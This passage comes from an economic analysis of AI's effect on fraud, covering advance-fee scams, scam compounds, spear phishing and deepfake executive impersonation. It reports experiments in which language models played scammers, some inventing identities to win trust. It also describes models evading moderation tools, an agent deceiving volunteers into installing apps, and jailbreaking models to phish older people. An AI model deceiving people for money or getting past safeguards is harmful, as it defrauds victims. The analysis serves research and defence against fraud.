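The figures in the table above hold only if a chatbot is as persuasive as a human scammer. If a chatbot could close only half of the cases that a human could, the density would halve. At a tenth of the cost per conversation, the scammer would then find 284 victims per million people, compared with 302 when humans did the work. His profit would still be about 8% higher because he would save so much on labour. Scammers could therefore adopt chatbots widely without increasing the number of victims.

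### Chatbots that answer the replies

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's explanation to language models soon after ChatGPT's release. They argued that experiments on whether ChatGPT writes better phishing emails miss the main risk, because scammers already get enough replies and are limited by the labour of persuading people to pay. A chatbot could try to persuade hundreds or thousands of people at once. Its tendency to state falsehoods confidently, a problem in most uses, would help the scammer.

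They also expected the pool of victims to grow, since more people would believe a subtle, flexible scammer than would believe one claiming to be the king of Nigeria. In Herley's terms, they predicted both a lower C and a higher density of victims, d. The second prediction could matter more. In the example with a density of 0.1%, a tenfold cut in C raises the number of victims per million from 302 to 681. If density also tripled, the number would be about 2,480. But the evidence that conversations have become cheap is much stronger than the evidence that more people now fall for them.

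If answering replies costs almost nothing, the scammer no longer needs an absurd email to keep people away. How low the cost must be depends on density. After the tenfold cut, a scammer facing a density of 1% could profit by pursuing everyone, but he would earn about 39% less than by staying selective. At 0.1%, pursuing everyone would still lose money. With one viable person in 100,000 and a net gain of $1,000, pursuing everyone would be profitable only if each conversation cost less than a cent.

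Models are now close to that price. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play the seller in a small advance-fee fraud common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. The seller offers a free item, asks for a $70 delivery fee, or half of it in advance, and never delivers. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn.

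Running both sides of all these conversations cost $18.12, or 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. On the seller's side alone, the four cheapest models cost less than half a cent per payment. If the 1.5 cents per conversation were the only cost and each victim paid $70, answering everyone would be profitable if more than one person in about 4,600 paid.

That threshold depends heavily on other costs. A real fraud also needs listings, accounts that the marketplace hasn't yet banned and a way to move the money, all of which Squire left out of the experiment. If these came to $1 per conversation, the scammer would need one payment for about every 69 conversations. A further fall in the price of AI would then make almost no difference.

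The experiment also can't show how many real people would pay. Squire wrote all four buyers to want the furniture and to accept a delivery fee in principle, and warns against comparing their behaviour with human behaviour. The three easier buyers paid in 87–92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the fraud. The guarded buyer, who wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be traced, paid in 21%. Some models got past this demand by inventing a name or telephone number.

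Safeguards led to large differences in how the models behaved, but they may not hinder a scammer much. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Claude Opus usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery. DeepSeek got paid in 104 of its 120, more than any other model. A scammer needs only one willing model, and several of the willing ones were also the cheapest.

There is much less evidence from actual crime. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scams sent to mobile phones, could not distinguish human-written text from model-written text or estimate how much influence models had. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), insiders from long-running frauds reported that models sometimes write the opening messages, but did not report that models run the whole trust-building stage.

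Criminals might gain more from AI by using it to choose whom to pursue. A chatbot could begin every conversation and pass the most promising people to a human, so the sorting would no longer depend on the wording of one email. In Herley's model, when 0.1% of people are viable victims, improving the ranking from 95% to 99% accuracy raises the share of viable victims pursued from 30% to 68%. A tenfold cut in C has the same effect, but it wastes about 31,800 conversations per million people, compared with 2,300 for the better ranking. Herley doubted that scammers could build such a ranking, because they would need to learn from hundreds of examples of viable victims, which they lack. Cheaper conversations would make those examples less expensive to collect.

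### Fake victims

Defenders can use the same technology to waste scammers' time. Herley proposed adding plausible but worthless targets, which lowers the density of viable ones. Assuming a 90% accurate ranking of targets and a gain per successful attack of 20 times the cost of each attack, he calculated that lowering the density from 1% to 0.1% cuts the number of victims 45-fold. Lowering it from one in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number 3,500-fold.

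*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a contest between automated scammers and bots that pose as victims. The bots try to keep the conversation going until the scammer reveals an account for receiving money, which defenders can then report. In the simulation, scamming became unprofitable when between 55% and 60% of the people a scammer contacted were bots. Reaching that share would take an enormous number of bots. However, the simulation assumes that everyone who isn't a bot is a genuine victim and that just over half of them pay at the baseline, which is very different from Herley's assumption. If most of a scammer's real contacts already dropped out, the scammer would have less profit to lose, so a smaller share of bots might be enough.

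Satyam and colleagues also cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth of its original level. The scammer stopped abandoning suspicious conversations, the average conversation lengthened from 9.9 to 13.4 turns, and his average payoff per conversation rose by 37%. But he revealed accounts to the bots more often, so he ran out of his 50 money-mule accounts after 543 conversations instead of 758, and his total payoff fell by about 2%.

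A difference of 2% means little, since three runs at the same baseline settings lasted from 681 to 1,077 conversations. The result also depends on the scammer having a fixed supply of accounts. If he could recruit new mules as fast as the bots exposed the old ones, he would keep the extra 37% per conversation.

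## Romance and investment fraud run from scam compounds

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. Many people call it "pig butchering", a name some researchers avoid because it demeans the victims. Like advance-fee fraud, it is a cost-bound attack, but the conversations last far longer and a victim can lose their life savings. Many of these scams come from compounds in Southeast Asia, guarded complexes where crime groups house large workforces that include many trafficking victims. Forced labor costs these groups less than hired labor would, so replacing workers with AI saves less money here than in most frauds.

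### How a compound divides the work

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The paper also draws on interviews with five victims of the scams. It divides the fraud into stages called Hook, Line and Sinker.

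In the Hook stage, workers send "wrong number" texts or approach people through dating and social media profiles. They ask about people's jobs, families and investment experience, and the team drops anyone who has little money or seldom replies. In the Line stage, a worker uses a false persona and a playbook to send the target friendly messages every day for weeks or months. In the Sinker stage, a senior specialist takes over. The target joins a fake investment platform, sees invented gains and can often withdraw a small sum, which encourages larger deposits. When the target tries to withdraw more, the scammers demand fees or freeze the account.

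In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on Hook and Line. This figure is a headcount from a single division, but it is often used as the share of the work that AI could take over. Nobody has measured what share of the messages comes from a script. One survivor described copying and pasting scripted dialogue, but also long training in how to give the target "emotional value".

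Several inputs are cheap. A survivor heard from his team leader that a copy of an investment platform, with its source code, cost a little over $200, and identities for registering profiles cost $70–100. Developers may build a compound and lease space in it to separate companies, according to Fortune (2025), so a new scam company doesn't have to pay for the whole site. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a complex of around 197 acres.

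### What a worker costs and brings in

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 scam workers from 66 countries. Most had been deceived about the job or its conditions. Survivors described working 16 to 19 hours a day, sometimes for months without a day off, under threat of beatings and torture.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) put the annual profits of the region's scam centres at just under $40 billion in an April 2025 press release carried by Prachatai English. Dividing this by a UN estimate of 300,000 workers gives about $133,000 each, though both figures are rough and not everyone in a compound scams people. A Bangladeshi survivor told OHCHR that he had to sign a contract to make $200,000 in 18 months, which happens to be the same amount per year. A Thai survivor reported a target of $9,500 a day, or more than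 $3 million a year. Managers set such targets partly to justify fines and beatings, so the targets are poor evidence of what workers bring in.

The cost of this labour is harder to establish. Most of the survivors OHCHR interviewed received some wages, but always less than the operators had promised. Operators also pay for recruitment, travel, food, guards and bribes. One worker had to pay over $3,000 to leave, and operators demanded $4,500 from another, supposedly to cover recruitment and living costs. These sums roughly indicate what a worker costs to acquire and keep, although operators had an incentive to inflate them.

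Some workers also bring in money without defrauding anyone. OHCHR heard of ransom demands of $30,000, and other reports describe demands as high as $100,000. Syndicates also forced some survivors to open bank accounts or hand over existing ones, and used them as money-mule accounts. A compound that replaced these workers with software would lose both the ransoms and the accounts.

### Getting the money out

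Victims often pay in cryptocurrency, and unlike the password thieves' bank transfers around 2010, these payments can't be reversed. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei traced the money through Ethereum, one of the largest public cryptocurrency ledgers, starting from addresses that victims had reported. They estimate that criminals spent only 0.33% of the money on transaction costs while moving and disguising it, compared with earlier estimates of 4% to 20% for other laundering methods.

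The 0.33% figure leaves out the main expense, which is getting money into or out of the exchanges that trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Some services sell openly tainted cryptocurrency at 10–20% below the normal price to compensate buyers for the risk of seizure or prosecution, according to an analysis by the blockchain company Chainalysis published by Asia Times.

Even so, a thief who accepts a 20% discount keeps 80% of the money, while sellers of stolen bank passwords got at most 5% of the balance. The difficulty of cashing out therefore seems to limit romance-baiting much less than it limited password theft.

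Money laundering still depends on people. Mule networks remain mostly manual, and one vendor accepted same-day jobs only if mules or staff were available and charged about $4,220 extra for long trips. Mule networks took 1,277 days to process their first $1 billion, compared with 236 days for services that sell tainted cryptocurrency, some of which are automated.

Nobody knows how much spare laundering capacity exists. Chainalysis counted $16.1 billion passing through Chinese-language laundering networks in 2025, while a Senate Banking Committee advisory quotes a figure of over $100 billion from TRM Labs, a Chainalysis competitor. Griffin and Mei traced $27.8 billion a year into suspicious exchange accounts between 2021 and 2023, with a range of $16.9 billion to $33.8 billion under other tracing rules. Some of that money may come from activities other than these scams. A critic of their earlier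 $75 billion total suspected double counting, according to Protos' *Blockchain forensics expert has doubts over $75B ‘pig butchering’ report*.

Using AI to improve conversations with victims doesn't reduce the risk that exchanges will freeze a scam operation's funds or that governments will seize them. In October 2025 the United States indicted Chen Zhi, a businessman linked to Cambodia's Prince Holding Group, and seized 127,000 bitcoins worth $14 billion, about a third of UNODC's estimate of the industry's annual profits.

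### AI at the workers' desks

From late 2024 the researchers asked insiders specifically about AI, and all 34 said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in drafts to improve the tone, translated messages, or gave the model a chat history and asked for a reply. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described more ambitious pilots, such as one worker using a model to answer several targets at once. No one reported a model running the whole Line stage.

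C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined commercial software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One product translated over 100 languages. Another managed conversations on 15 platforms, wrote automatic replies and helped scammers pass a victim to a colleague. A third analysed employees' behaviour and changes in the targets' mood, probably to check whether workers were meeting their quotas. AI can thus make forced labour cheaper to supervise, which reduces the incentive to replace the workers with AI.

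AI may also make workers cheaper to recruit. OHCHR reports that criminals use AI to search social media for people with money or job troubles, and Interpol officials say it produces realistic job adverts within seconds.

Model providers have trouble spotting this use. When the researchers ran 250 synthetic Hook and Line conversations through three moderation tools, none correctly identified the scam. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but for the wrong reasons, such as labeling a friendly joke as harassment. A compound's messages at these stages are mostly kind and ordinary, and someone else asks for money later.

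### A week with a chatbot

The same study tested whether a model could run the Line stage without help. Its agent, built mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote short messages with typos, waited before answering and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The study enrolled 32 volunteers, of whom 22 finished. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, a human and the agent, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

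On average across the trust questionnaires, the volunteers trusted the agent more than the human partners. If they trusted both equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about seven of every 1,000 such trials (p = 0.007). Volunteers sent the agent 70–80% of their messages. The agent persuaded 46% of them to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners.

The result for trust is stronger than the one for compliance. Of the 22 volunteers, ten (46%) installed the agent's app and four (18%) installed the human's. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.03. If any of the four installed only the human's app, the p-value is at least 0.07. The human also recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, under different pretexts, so some people may simply have preferred the productivity app.

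The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice and may face a beating if they fail, so the trial doesn't show that an AI would outperform them. It also doesn't show how many people the agent could keep talking, because the volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Real targets can stop replying, and many do early on. On the other hand, the models are now more than a year old, and the volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than many real targets.

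Installing a free app is a reasonable stand-in for agreeing to try an investment platform, but a poor one for sending money. Recipients of Storm's spam were far more willing to run a free program than to buy pills. The gap could be larger or smaller in romance-baiting, because the victim has spent weeks getting to know the scammer.

The trial is therefore better evidence that a model can do scam workers' labour than that it would increase victims' losses. A model can keep up a friendship for a week and win a small favour, so it can probably do much of the work that comes before a victim is handed to a senior specialist. It is unknown whether the people a model hands over are as likely to part with their savings as those a human worker does. If a model brought specialists twice as many people, but each was half as likely to pay, the compound would steal no more than before.

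### What replacing the workers would save

Take a division of 300 people, 260 of whom do Hook and Line work, in keeping with the 87% above. Suppose victims send it $3 million a month, which is roughly in line with the UN figures. Each conversation worker costs $1,000 a month, including food, guards and recruitment, and handles 30 conversations. In each conversation the scammer sends 600 messages a month, at one cent each if a model writes them. AI takes over half the conversations and performs exactly as well as the workers. Apart from the 87% share, the costs and workloads are invented:

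| Monthly item | Before AI | AI handles half the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering, at 15% of receipts | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Accounts, phone numbers and contact lists | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Conversation workers | $260,000 | $130,000 |
| AI | $0 | $23,000 |
| Specialists, managers, rent and protection | $340,000 | $340,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$1,200,000** | **$1,093,000** |
| **Profit** | **$1,800,000** | **$1,907,000** |

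Halving the number of workers who talk to victims cuts total costs by 9% and raises profit by 6%. These workers are 87% of the staff but only 22% of the costs, so even a free AI that replaced all of them would cut the operation's costs by a factor of only 1.3.

Forced labour accounts for much of this. If the division had to hire free workers at $3,000 a month, the same change would save $367,000 instead of $107,000. Insiders told the researchers that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for a model by the message. In this example, AI becomes cheaper once a message costs less than about 5.6 cents. The insiders' judgement dates from 2024 or 2025 and may no longer hold, since models played the seller cheaply in Squire's advance-fee experiment. But a romance scam lasts much longer, and a model costs more to run when it has to reread weeks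 of chat for every reply.

The division would gain far more by keeping all 260 workers and using AI to double the number of conversations. If receipts and all costs except labor also doubled, profit would rise by about $2 million a month, nearly 20 times the saving from halving the workforce. Even if the additional targets each brought in only half as much, profit would rise by about $740,000 a month.

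That plan needs twice as many promising targets and enough laundering capacity for the proceeds. If launderers could take only $3 million a month, the extra conversations would waste money. Targets may get easier to reach, though. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Human Security that AI is dramatically lowering the barriers to running scam phone farms, which use many phones to operate accounts in bulk. OHCHR also lists money laundering among the tasks for which scam operations use AI, so both limits may change.

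### Do operations that buy AI earn more?

Chainalysis has published the most widely quoted figures on this question. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, presented them to a US Senate committee in January. The company looked for scams whose cryptocurrency payments led to Chinese AI vendors, which often sell face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models over Telegram, and compared them with other scams:

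| Measure | Linked to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven interpreted the additional transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers reach and manage more victims at once. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* went further and described "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared operations that had bought AI with others that, as far as it could see, had not, rather than the same operation with and without AI.

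Large operations have more money to spend on tools and more conversations to use them on, so they may be more likely to buy AI. This alone could produce the whole difference in revenue between buyers and non-buyers. For example, large operations might earn $4 million and small ones $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If 77% of buyers were large but only 6% of non-buyers were, buyers would average about $3.2 million and non-buyers about $710,000.

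Other figures in the same testimony strongly support this explanation. Scams that involved buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that used phishing kits were 688 times more effective. It is much more likely that small scammers rarely buy accounts or kits than that a phishing kit multiplies a scammer's income by 688.

Size may also affect what Chainalysis can see, because an operation that makes nine times as many transfers gives investigators more chances to find a link to a vendor. Many scammers pay for AI by ordinary means, as Burns Koven acknowledged, so the "no visible link" group must include many AI users. If AI does raise revenue, this mislabelling would hide some of the effect, while the difference in size would exaggerate it. The true uplift could therefore be higher or lower than the 4.5-fold ratio, though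 size looks like the bigger problem.

Chainalysis could improve its comparison, using the kind of data it already has, by tracking each operation's receipts before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, alongside those of operations of similar size and growth that hadn't yet paid one. This would avoid comparing large scams with small ones, though the result would still be imperfect because a gang might buy AI just when it was expanding for other reasons.

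### Staff and languages in 2026

If AI were already replacing conversation workers on a large scale, compounds should need fewer of them. Neal Jetton, the head of Interpol's cybercrime directorate, told Bloomberg in *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) that he had seen no reduction in trafficking. He expected the number of "worker bees" to fall over time, since trafficking people across borders and bribing officials takes a lot of effort. But he thought operators would still need recruiters, engineers, and people to handle the money and coordinate the mules.

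Headcounts in 2026 are hard to interpret because governments were raiding compounds at the same time. OPB's *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (2026) describes workers stranded after operations closed, so a smaller workforce there wouldn't show that AI had replaced workers. Recruitment after the closures is better evidence of demand for labour, because gangs that could easily have switched to chatbots would have had little reason to keep recruiting. The Star's *What does a scam compound actually look like?* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering released survivors new compound jobs, with traffickers covering the cost of travel to other countries. VOD English's *Scam Networks Turn to Young Cambodians as Crackdown Intensifies* reports that networks were also turning to local workers.

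Since about 2022, cryptocurrency flows into romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday. Burns Koven cited this as evidence that people in East and Southeast Asia are important to the business. The drop also suggests that some essential part of the work stops when they take time off, although that part could be the final extraction of money from victims or the laundering, rather than the conversations.

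Raids may eventually give scam operators a stronger reason to automate than wages do. A few engineers with rented computing power can work from an apartment, which is easier to hide than a compound of 10,000 people. Fortune (2025) reports that some experts worry foreign governments would lose interest in the problem if operators automated, because fewer of their citizens would be at risk of trafficking.

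AI has made it easier for compounds to write in more languages. Insiders described using ChatGPT to reach targets in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. But Griffin and Mei found that payments from likely Chinese victims seemed to fall after China banned cryptocurrency trading in late 2021, while the scammers shifted to victims in the United States and Europe. That shift began about a year before ChatGPT's release, so it isn't by itself evidence of AI uplift.

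Scam compounds still seek people who speak their victims' languages, even though translation software is available. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that UNODC found industry adverts aimed at speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian and English. Compounds may want these speakers for phone calls, or for the last stage of the fraud, when a clumsy phrase could lose them a large payment. If the adverts become rare while scams in the same languages continue, that will be better evidence that software is replacing workers than a fall in headcount during a crackdown.

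## Targeted phishing and impersonation of executives

A phishing message is meant to trick someone into revealing a password, opening a harmful file or making a payment. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person, for example by mentioning their job or a colleague. Business email fraud, which the FBI calls business email compromise, often starts this way. The attacker poses as an executive, a supplier or a lawyer and asks someone to send money.

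Until recently, a person had to research and write every tailored message. According to *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker also needed to understand social engineering and the target's native language and IT environment. Attackers therefore had reason to save this effort for people with access to a lot of money or data. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* cites Barracuda's estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches.

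### Thirty-four minutes or four cents

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) spent an average of 23 minutes researching each of four targets and 10 minutes writing each email by hand, or about 34 minutes per target. At $5.47 an hour, the Russian average wage that they use for a low-paid attacker, that labour costs $3.10. They also built a tool in which one language model searched the web for information about a person and another wrote the email, at a cost of about four cents.

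They then sent emails to 101 people, recruited mainly at universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. Each person received one of four kinds of email:

| Kind of email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

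The tool found accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets and researched the wrong person in 4% of cases. Human review took at least a minute per email and barely raised the click rate. In the team's previous study, AI-written emails reached click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques.

Each group had only about 25 members, so 12% means three clicks and 54% means 13 or 14. The gap between spam and the other emails is too large to be chance, but the true difference between the human and AI emails, which tied, could be almost 28 percentage points in either direction. The human experts wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The AI therefore matched a good template aimed at students and researchers, but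 the trial didn't test it against a human who had studied each target.

These results are two years old, and both models are long out of date. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates for the same number of participants, so it isn't a new test.

### Larger trials and older targets

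The most informative later study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested about 7,700 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig. A senior researcher tailored some of the emails by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Of the people who received these, 24.2% clicked, compared with 10.0% for emails tailored by AI and about 4% for generic ones. The AI emails cost about three cents each.

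The human did much better than the AI, but only 100 people were in the hand-written group. The researchers used small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that they could run privately, and stronger models might close the gap. The staff also knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates.

The near-tripling of clicks relative to generic emails overstates what tailoring adds, because only people with information about them online could receive a tailored email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information online, and about 7% of them clicked on the AI-written version and 5% on the human-written one. Compared with this group, AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2. The emails also differed in topic, which may account for some of the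 remaining difference.

More information about a target didn't make the AI's emails more effective. People with the least information online clicked 12.7% of the time, compared with 6.3% for those with the most. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it and lose the details that made the email personal.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for why extra detail can backfire. They showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails containing one of four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each additional level raised the odds that someone said they would click by 28%, so going from the lowest to the highest roughly doubled them. But vague or incorrect details made people suspicious, as did a request through the wrong channel. The participants knew all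 the emails were fake, so their answers show what seems believable rather than what people do when working through a full inbox.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Each received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether older people are more vulnerable than younger ones or whether AI emails work better on them than ordinary scams. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

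### What a click is worth

The 12 people Heiding and Lermen describe as "compromised" had only opened a link. To steal a password, an attacker also needs the person to type it in. The password may not be enough if the account requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The attacker then has to find something worth stealing and get the money out. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

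The profitability model in the 2024 study covers these later steps with a single number, the share of clicks that turn into money. Heiding and colleagues multiply this share by the click rate and an average payoff of $136, then subtract the costs. They had no data on criminals, so they used the middle figure from online marketing, where about 2.35% of visits lead to a sale. At that rate, an attacker on Russian wages would earn $2.00 an hour less than in an ordinary job if he wrote each email by hand, and $94.80 an hour more if he used the fully automated tool. At 7.9%, the highest conversion rate they tried, automated phishing was over 50 times as profitable as phishing by hand.

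Much of this gap comes from how the model counts labour. It assigns 30 minutes to every human-written email, even though the experts' email went to everyone in their group. Divided among 25 people, that is just over a minute each. The human email would then earn $1.61 per recipient at the middle conversion rate, compared with $1.58 for the AI. AI has a large advantage only when the targets are too different for one template to work for all of them, as they would be in most big campaigns.

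The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this makes all their profit estimates too high.

The Braunschweig figures allow a fairer comparison, because the human there tailored every email. Suppose a criminal targets 10,000 office workers. Seven minutes of work at $5.47 an hour, plus Heiding's estimate of one cent for sending, comes to 65 cents per hand-written email. An AI email costs four cents. Suppose also that one click in 100 gives the criminal a chance to steal $1,000, which is an invented figure. In the profit equation, G is $1,000 and p is the click rate times 1% times the share of thefts he can cash out. Leaving out the setup cost F, his profits are:

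| Share of thefts cashed out | Profit, written by hand | Profit, written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $17,700 | $9,600 |
| 25% | −$450 | $2,100 |
| 10% | −$4,080 | $600 |
| 2% | −$6,016 | −$200 |

If cashing out is easy, the higher click rate of human-written emails is worth more than the labour of writing them. Writing by hand is the better choice when the average click is worth more than about $4.30, and it loses money below about $2.70. AI emails are profitable down to 40 cents a click. AI therefore helps attackers most with targets worth too little to justify the seven minutes it takes to write each email by hand. It is also faster, since one person would need about 29 working weeks to write 10,000 emails by hand.

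The setup cost can change these results. Heiding and colleagues estimated that their tool took 260 hours to develop, worth $16,120 at an engineer's wage. To recover that cost, the criminal would need about 16,800 targets if he could cash out every theft and almost 270,000 if he could cash out a tenth of them. Coding models have probably since made such a tool much cheaper to build.

In the table, the criminal can always cash out the same share of thefts, however many there are. Suppose instead that he has accounts to receive only five payments. The AI campaign gives him ten chances to steal $1,000, but he can take only five, so he makes $4,600 after costs. If he emails 100,000 people instead of 10,000, he spends another $3,600 and steals nothing more.

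### Reversible payments and scarce accounts

Florêncio and Herley found this kind of fixed limit in the theft of US bank passwords, where thieves had far more passwords than they had money mules. They inferred it from the guarantees banks give customers. US rules limit a consumer's liability for a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50, and most banks refund the whole amount. If a password were enough to make an irreversible, untraceable transfer, any customer could send money to an account she secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks can offer the guarantee only because they can reverse or trace such transfers.

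A thief could avoid mules by opening accounts under false names, but this required forged documents and a visit to a branch, often in front of a camera. Banks also quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money. If each account handles five transfers before it is frozen, the thief needs a new account for every five victims. Recruiting mules through fake work-from-home jobs was cheaper, but the thief had to find people who would believe the job was real.

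The liability rule didn't protect businesses, which also have larger balances. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small organisations around 2010 and 2011, totalling about $5 million, but banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of that. A journalist chose which cases to write about, so the typical recovery rate may have been different.

More recent figures suggest that the receiving account is still a weak point. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau asked banks to stop payments in 3,900 cases that year and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. These cases include technical-support scams and account takeovers as well as business email fraud. They also cover only a small, favourable selection of the $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported. Most victims probably contact the FBI too late for a freeze or pay in a form that banks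 can't stop.

Scammers used the same bank account in two cases in 2025. In March, a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to the account after receiving false payment instructions from a "title company". The account's owner was the victim of another scam, in which someone had told him to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The recipient's bank had already frozen the account, so it raised the alarm and the sending bank recalled the money. A gang with plenty of accounts would have had no reason to risk $6 million on one that had already drawn a complaint.

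Other evidence points to a larger supply of mules. The FBI reports that criminals who take over a bank account sometimes make 50 or more transfers at once to different accounts at several banks, so at least some gangs can assemble dozens of accounts for a single theft. Neither observation gives today's ratio of stolen credentials to mules, so Cisco's old estimate of up to 10,000 to one shouldn't be treated as current.

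Cryptocurrency has loosened this limit for romance-baiting and other investment frauds, which account for most of the $11.4 billion in cryptocurrency losses reported to the FBI in 2025. It helps less at the start of a business email fraud, because a finance department that normally pays suppliers by bank transfer would find a request for cryptocurrency odd. The criminal can convert the money to cryptocurrency later, but still needs a bank account to receive the first payment.

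Instant payments should also help criminals, because they leave less time to notice a fraud and freeze the money. How much they have helped is unclear. The FBI's list of payment methods groups wires with other bank transfers and has no separate category for instant payments.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong at Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. It asked for a secret transaction. According to Fortune (2024), he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. The South China Morning Post reports that the money went to five bank accounts over about a week.

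Everyone else on the call was fake. A police officer quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024) said the scammers had found YouTube video and audio of the people they impersonated and copied them using deepfake technology, which imitates a real person's face or voice. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that Arup later confirmed that "fake voices and images were used".

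The scammers seem to have used the deepfake specifically to overcome the doubts of an employee who had already received the request. This didn't require much conversation. According to The Standard, the fake executive spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The scammers also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more convincing. It is impossible to know whether these would have been enough without the group call.

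If the video call raised the chance of success by just ten percentage points, it was worth about $2.6 million on average, before laundering costs, which would justify a lot of preparation. But the call did not help the gang receive the money. For that, the gang needed five accounts that could take an average of $5 million each without a bank stopping the transfers, and it needed the company not to notice for a week.

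### Ordinary business email fraud

Most business email fraud doesn't need fake video. A criminal who knows that a payment is due can send new bank details at the right moment, from a hijacked account or from an address that looks like the real one. In August 2025, for example, home buyers wired more than $449,000 after an email from someone posing as their lawyers. They were already expecting the request, so a cloned voice would have added little. The full amount was still in the receiving account when the FBI asked the bank to freeze it.

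The FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email fraud in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only 135, or about one in 180, mentioned AI. These accounted for $30.3 million, or 1% of the losses. They include cases in which the victim thought AI had written the emails, so at most 135 complaints mentioned a cloned voice or face.

The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI surely misses many cases. A victim may never learn that a caller's voice was artificial, and AI-written text is even harder to recognise. In April 2025, Barracuda's detectors attributed 14% of emails of this kind to AI, about 25 times the share of complaints that mention it. The first figure covers attempts and the second covers successful or suspected frauds, but the gap suggests that victims rarely notice AI text. Cloned voices and faces are probably easier to recognise afterwards, because the impersonated person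 can say they were never on the call. Even if the FBI's count were ten times too low, about 95% of complaints would not involve AI.

Scammers also use voice cloning against families, by imitating a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025. That is much less than the losses from business email fraud, although this figure too depends on what victims notice and report.

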